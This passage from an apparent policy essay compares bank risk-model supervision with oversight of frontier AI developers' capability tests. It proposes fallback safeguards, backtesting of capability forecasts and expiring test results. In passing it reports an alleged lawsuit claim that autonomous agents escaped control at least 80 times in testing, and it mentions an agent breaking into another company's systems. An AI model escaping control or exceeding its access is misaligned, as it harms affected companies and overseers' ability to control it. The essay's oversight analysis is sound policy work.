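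### No standardised approach to return to

An AI supervisor that rejected a developer's results would have no equivalent of the standardised risk weights to fall back on. Leicht (2026) raises a related problem in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks calls to slow AI development have stalled because nobody knows what slowing down would mean in practice or how to enforce it.

However, a fallback does not have to be accurate, and the standardised approach for banks is not. It mainly has to exist before anyone needs it, apply equally to every company and be strict enough to give companies a reason to measure their risks well. For AI, it could be a fixed list of safeguards for any model that scores above a certain level on a common external test. Anthropic's published safeguards for Opus 4 would make a reasonable first draft for weapons risks, because they cover monitoring, access and security.

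Altman wrote in November, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, that developers had agreed under a White House accord to establish standards and best practices. That gives the discussion a place to start, but if developers agree only on a measure and leave the safeguards to each company, a supervisor will still have nothing to impose when it stops trusting a developer's tests.

### Few losses to check forecasts against

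Banks record defaults and trading losses every year, so their risk models can be backtested against those records. Nobody can backtest a forecast that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it would be absurd to wait for enough cases to do so.

Banks also have little data on loans to large companies, and regulators responded with floors and limits on modelling rather than trusting the banks' own judgement. If AI regulators followed this precedent, they would respond to scarce data with a stronger default.

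A supervisor could still backtest forecasts of a model's dangerous skills without waiting for a disaster. Suppose a developer states, for each of 20 dangerous skills, a score that it is 95% confident nobody will exceed with that model in the following six months. Outside testers then try to beat the scores. If the developer's confidence is justified, they should beat one on average. If the 20 results were also independent, they would beat four or more only about 1.6% of the time, so five successes would be strong evidence that the developer had set its scores too low. One new technique might raise many scores together, though, and the supervisor would have to allow for the bad runs this would cause. This suggestion is another analogy, this time with the VaR backtest, and nobody appears to run such a scheme with consequences attached.

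Failures during testing provide a second source of data. According to The Rupture Brief, California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, which gives it a count of failures that harmed nobody. These figures depend on how hard people look and how honestly companies report, but so did the loss data that banks collected for their operational risk models.

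### No permission to withdraw

Unlike banks, most AI developers do not need approval to rely on their own tests. A supervisor that declared those tests worthless would also achieve little if the developer could then rewrite the framework that uses the results.

A legislature could create a permission that the supervisor can withdraw, without requiring a licence for every model. It would only have to set the thresholds and safeguards in law and let developers use their own evaluations to show that a safeguard is unnecessary. If the supervisor withdrew permission to rely on those evaluations, the developer could still release a model with the full set of safeguards. Similarly, a bank that loses permission to use its internal models returns to the standardised approach.

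Who sets the thresholds matters as much as how strict they are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for slower progress. A limit on capability can benefit the leading company by stopping its rivals before they catch up. The objection has less force against Amodei's November essay, which asks for legislation and argues that states should be free to go further than federal law. It applies fully to limits that developers agree among themselves, such as Pachocki's, unless someone outside the industry enforces them.

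### Harm that reserves cannot cover

Capital protects depositors because a bank can lose no more on its loans than it lent, and capital equal to a fraction of that amount covers the losses in most bad years. An AI developer can harm people who have no dealings with it, and the company's size does not limit that harm. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could not set aside enough for a disaster that cost $1 trillion, and money would not restore lost lives.

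Reserves or insurance could still pay for ordinary damage, such as cleaning up after an agent breaks into another company's systems. Amodei argues that developers should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety and regulation is also needed. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses this passage. Liability falls short partly because a company can lose at most its own value, so it has too little reason to avoid a harm many times larger. Bank shareholders likewise have too little reason to worry about losses beyond their stake.

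The best defence of the comparison is that capital requirements also act before any loss occurs, by making risky business more expensive. Safeguards, testing and restrictions on release can also act in advance for AI, but they have to work every time because no reserve will absorb a failure. A bank supervisor can reasonably let a flawed model run for a year with a capital multiplier that is roughly right on average. For the most dangerous AI capabilities, a safety margin that is right on average will be too small about half the time. A supervisor should therefore set the margin near the top of the plausible range, and attach conditions to the permission rather than set a deadline for fixing the flaw.

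### Repair deadlines and the pace of new models

The ECB often allows 12 to 18 months for a repair, which is workable because a bank's loan book changes slowly and a limitation that fits it now will usually still fit a year later. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in 12 months and 32-fold in 18. In the earlier illustration, the developer's model had a horizon of 18 hours, which would reach about 180 hours by the shorter deadline and almost 580 by the longer one. The model would pass the 40-hour threshold long before the developer had repaired its test.

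AI developers also produce new models quickly. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. At that pace, a developer could build about a dozen models in 18 months, and by then it would probably have retired the one whose test the supervisor criticised.

But a developer can repair a test much faster than a bank can rebuild a loss history. It can rerun a test with more attempts within days, and Anthropic planned to strengthen its classifiers against newly discovered tricks within days to weeks. Repair periods of 30 to 60 days therefore look feasible for fixing weak elicitation, but less so when the developer has to invent harder tasks. A rushed test may also be worse than the old one.

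Supervisors could also let test results expire, which is again a suggestion and not an existing proposal. Until a developer submitted an accepted test of its latest model, the supervisor would assume that the developer's models had improved at the usual pace since the last accepted test. The developer with 18 hours would count as having 27 hours after about two months and would reach the 40-hour threshold after 4.1 months. A late repair would automatically lead to stronger safeguards, whereas the ECB has to decide what to do when a bank misses a deadline.

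Slowing development would also reduce the mismatch. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to 7.2, horizons would grow about threefold over a 12-month repair instead of tenfold. Even then, the developer in the illustration would pass its 40-hour threshold after a little more than eight months, so a deadline as long as the ones banks get would still need a margin or a default alongside it.
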